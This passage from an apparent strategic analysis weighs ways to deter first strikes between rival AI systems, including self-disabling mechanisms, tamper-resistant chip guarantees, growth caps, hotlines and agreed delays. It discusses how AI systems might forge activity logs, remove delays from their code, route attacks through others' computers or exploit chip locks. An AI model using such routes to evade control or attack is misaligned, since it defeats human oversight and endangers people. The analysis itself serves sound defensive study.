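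*Automatic degradation* needs no third party. A mechanism detects a first strike and locks or destroys some of the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres. If the mechanism works 80 percent of the time, it has to destroy more than 2,500 to bring First down from 5,000 to below 3,000. Bringing First below 2,000, where the critical risk passes one half, requires destroying more than 3,750, or three quarters of what the attacker would have had. Few systems would agree to install something so destructive unless they trusted it never to go off by mistake.

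*Active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, are a barrier to striking first. Patell and Guest take the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, but they doubt that a shield could reliably detect whether an attack has happened. Its owner might feed it false evidence of an attack to unlock it, or the enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. Each side would also push for detection criteria that it secretly knew how to fool.

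Automatic degradation could let a rival disarm the owner by forging evidence that the owner had struck first. Patell and Guest think that hiding a signal may often be easier than forging an authenticated one, but the opposite may be true of physical sensors such as radar. They are also unsure whether to add an override. A very powerful state might use it to escape punishment, but a false alarm could be disastrous without it.

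Deciding whether an act counts as a first strike is probably even harder between AI systems, because a theft can look like the start of an all-out attack and the mechanism might have seconds to decide. If both systems attacked within the same second, the mechanism would also need a trustworthy record of which moved first.

Geographic limits avoid much of this difficulty, because a missile can be built to disable itself over the rival's territory based only on its location, without determining who started the war. Location is less useful for limiting software, because an AI system can attack a distant computer without moving any copies there. The limit would have to cover which computers its copies may contact, and the system could try to get around it by working through someone else's computer.

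A strict limit also blocks retaliation. If A can't reach B's computers, B doesn't have to fear an attack from A, but it can also attack A without risking retaliation. Both systems would therefore need to accept the limit together. If they exempted a reserve so that it could retaliate, the reserve could also strike first.

Patell and Guest add that all these mechanisms would have to cover most of a side's weapons, and that a side could build new weapons or train a new AI system without them. A system could promise to help build only successors with the same limits, but Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult. Such a promise could also make mistakes permanent, since humans might be unable to correct a system designed to pass on its rules unchanged.

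Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a first strike. A rival might doubt that overwhelming superiority is possible, that its opponent will achieve it, and that the opponent would use it to attack. If the rival puts each of these at 50 percent, it estimates a 12.5 percent chance of being attacked. Measures that halved its estimate that the opponent would use its superiority to attack would lower that chance to about 6 percent. This is enough if the rival's critical risk, the chance of being attacked above which it would strike first, is 10 percent.

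### Guarantees built into chips

Many of these measures depend on rivals being able to check what each other's computers are doing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a second processor, sealed against tampering, beside each AI chip. This processor could prove facts about what the chip has done and restrict what it will do. Two AI systems might use such hardware to show each other how many copies they were running, or to enforce a limit that neither could remove by rewriting its software.

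Both sides would have to trust the design of the device's processor. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the processor together, justifying every choice. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself if the two gave different results.

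Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they test one device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one tampered device when a cheat has altered 1,000, but only about a 1 percent chance when the cheat has altered 10. Sampling would therefore work much better against a secret army of copies than against the escape of a single one, and Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device.

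Small stocks of unregistered chips would remain, which they think wouldn't matter much for governing the most powerful models. These stocks might matter more in a war between AI systems, where a few hidden copies of a system could be enough to exploit a flaw.

The lock could also be used as a weapon. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might use a hidden defect to restrict another's chips. An AI system that could lock all its rival's chips at once would have an ideal first strike, so a guarantee meant to lower First could raise it instead. At the least, each side would need a way to retaliate that didn't rely on the same lock. Patell and Guest note that the technology may still take several years to develop.

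### Slowing shifts in power

Goldstein suggests weakening the motive for preventive war by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

Fearon's model gives an idea of how tight the cap would have to be. A declining side never attacks, however cheap war is, if the rival's chance of winning next period, multiplied by the discount factor, is no higher than its chance now. Suppose that the rival's present chance of winning is 50 percent:

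| What a prize next period is worth compared with one now | Highest safe chance of winning next period |
|---|---|
| 90% | 55.6% |
| 95% | 52.6% |
| 99% | 50.5% |

A cap on growth that would satisfy a government might not satisfy a very patient AI system. Since only uneven growth is dangerous, requiring both systems to advance together could work better than slowing both.

A system could stay under a cap on test scores while finding a single flaw that greatly improved its chances in a war. AI systems already help to develop their successors, and enforcing the cap would mean restricting that work. If both sides know that a cap is coming, the one behind has a reason to hurry before it takes effect, which could cause the shift in power that the cap was meant to prevent.

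### Lowering the estimated risk of attack

The remaining measures make a side less likely to believe that an attack is coming, without changing the payoffs. The simplest is a promise not to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally make this pledge about each other's AI projects, while dispersing and strengthening their own. Patell and Guest consider private assurances weak evidence, since an aggressor would offer them too, but they think regular contact still helps a rival notice changes in intentions.

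A *hotline* is a direct channel for explaining alarming events. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. When Israel mistakenly attacked the USS Liberty, an American ship, during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft flying to the ship were only going to investigate. Without the message, Moscow might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

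Two AI systems could exchange such messages almost instantly, but an attacker would send reassuring messages too. The channel is more useful if it carries evidence that is hard to fake. Suppose that after an alarm, a system with a critical risk of 10 percent puts the chance of attack at 20 percent and asks to see its rival's activity logs. A peaceful rival can produce convincing logs 95 percent of the time, and an attacker can forge them 10 percent of the time. If the logs look convincing, the chance of attack falls to about 2.6 percent, and the system should wait. Convincing logs would still justify waiting as long as an attacker could forge them less than about 42 percent of the time. A hostile rival could also use requests for logs to learn about the other's defences, so the two systems would do well to agree in advance on what each may ask for.

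An *agreed delay* gives both sides time to check an alarm. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off round-the-clock alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced a matching step for Soviet bombers eight days later. After that, crews needed time to prepare the bombers for an attack, and preparations on that scale are hard to hide.

AI systems could promise to wait ten minutes after any alarm before attacking. If a rival needed an hour to delete a system's copies one by one, the system would lose about a sixth of them during the wait, but if every copy shared a flaw, it could lose them all. A safer rule would delay only attacks and leave each system free to repair flaws or disconnect its copies immediately. Rivals would still need proof that the delay was real, because a system can remove a delay from its code much faster than a crew can load a bomber. A timer in tamper-resistant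 hardware could provide that proof if it covered every copy able to attack.
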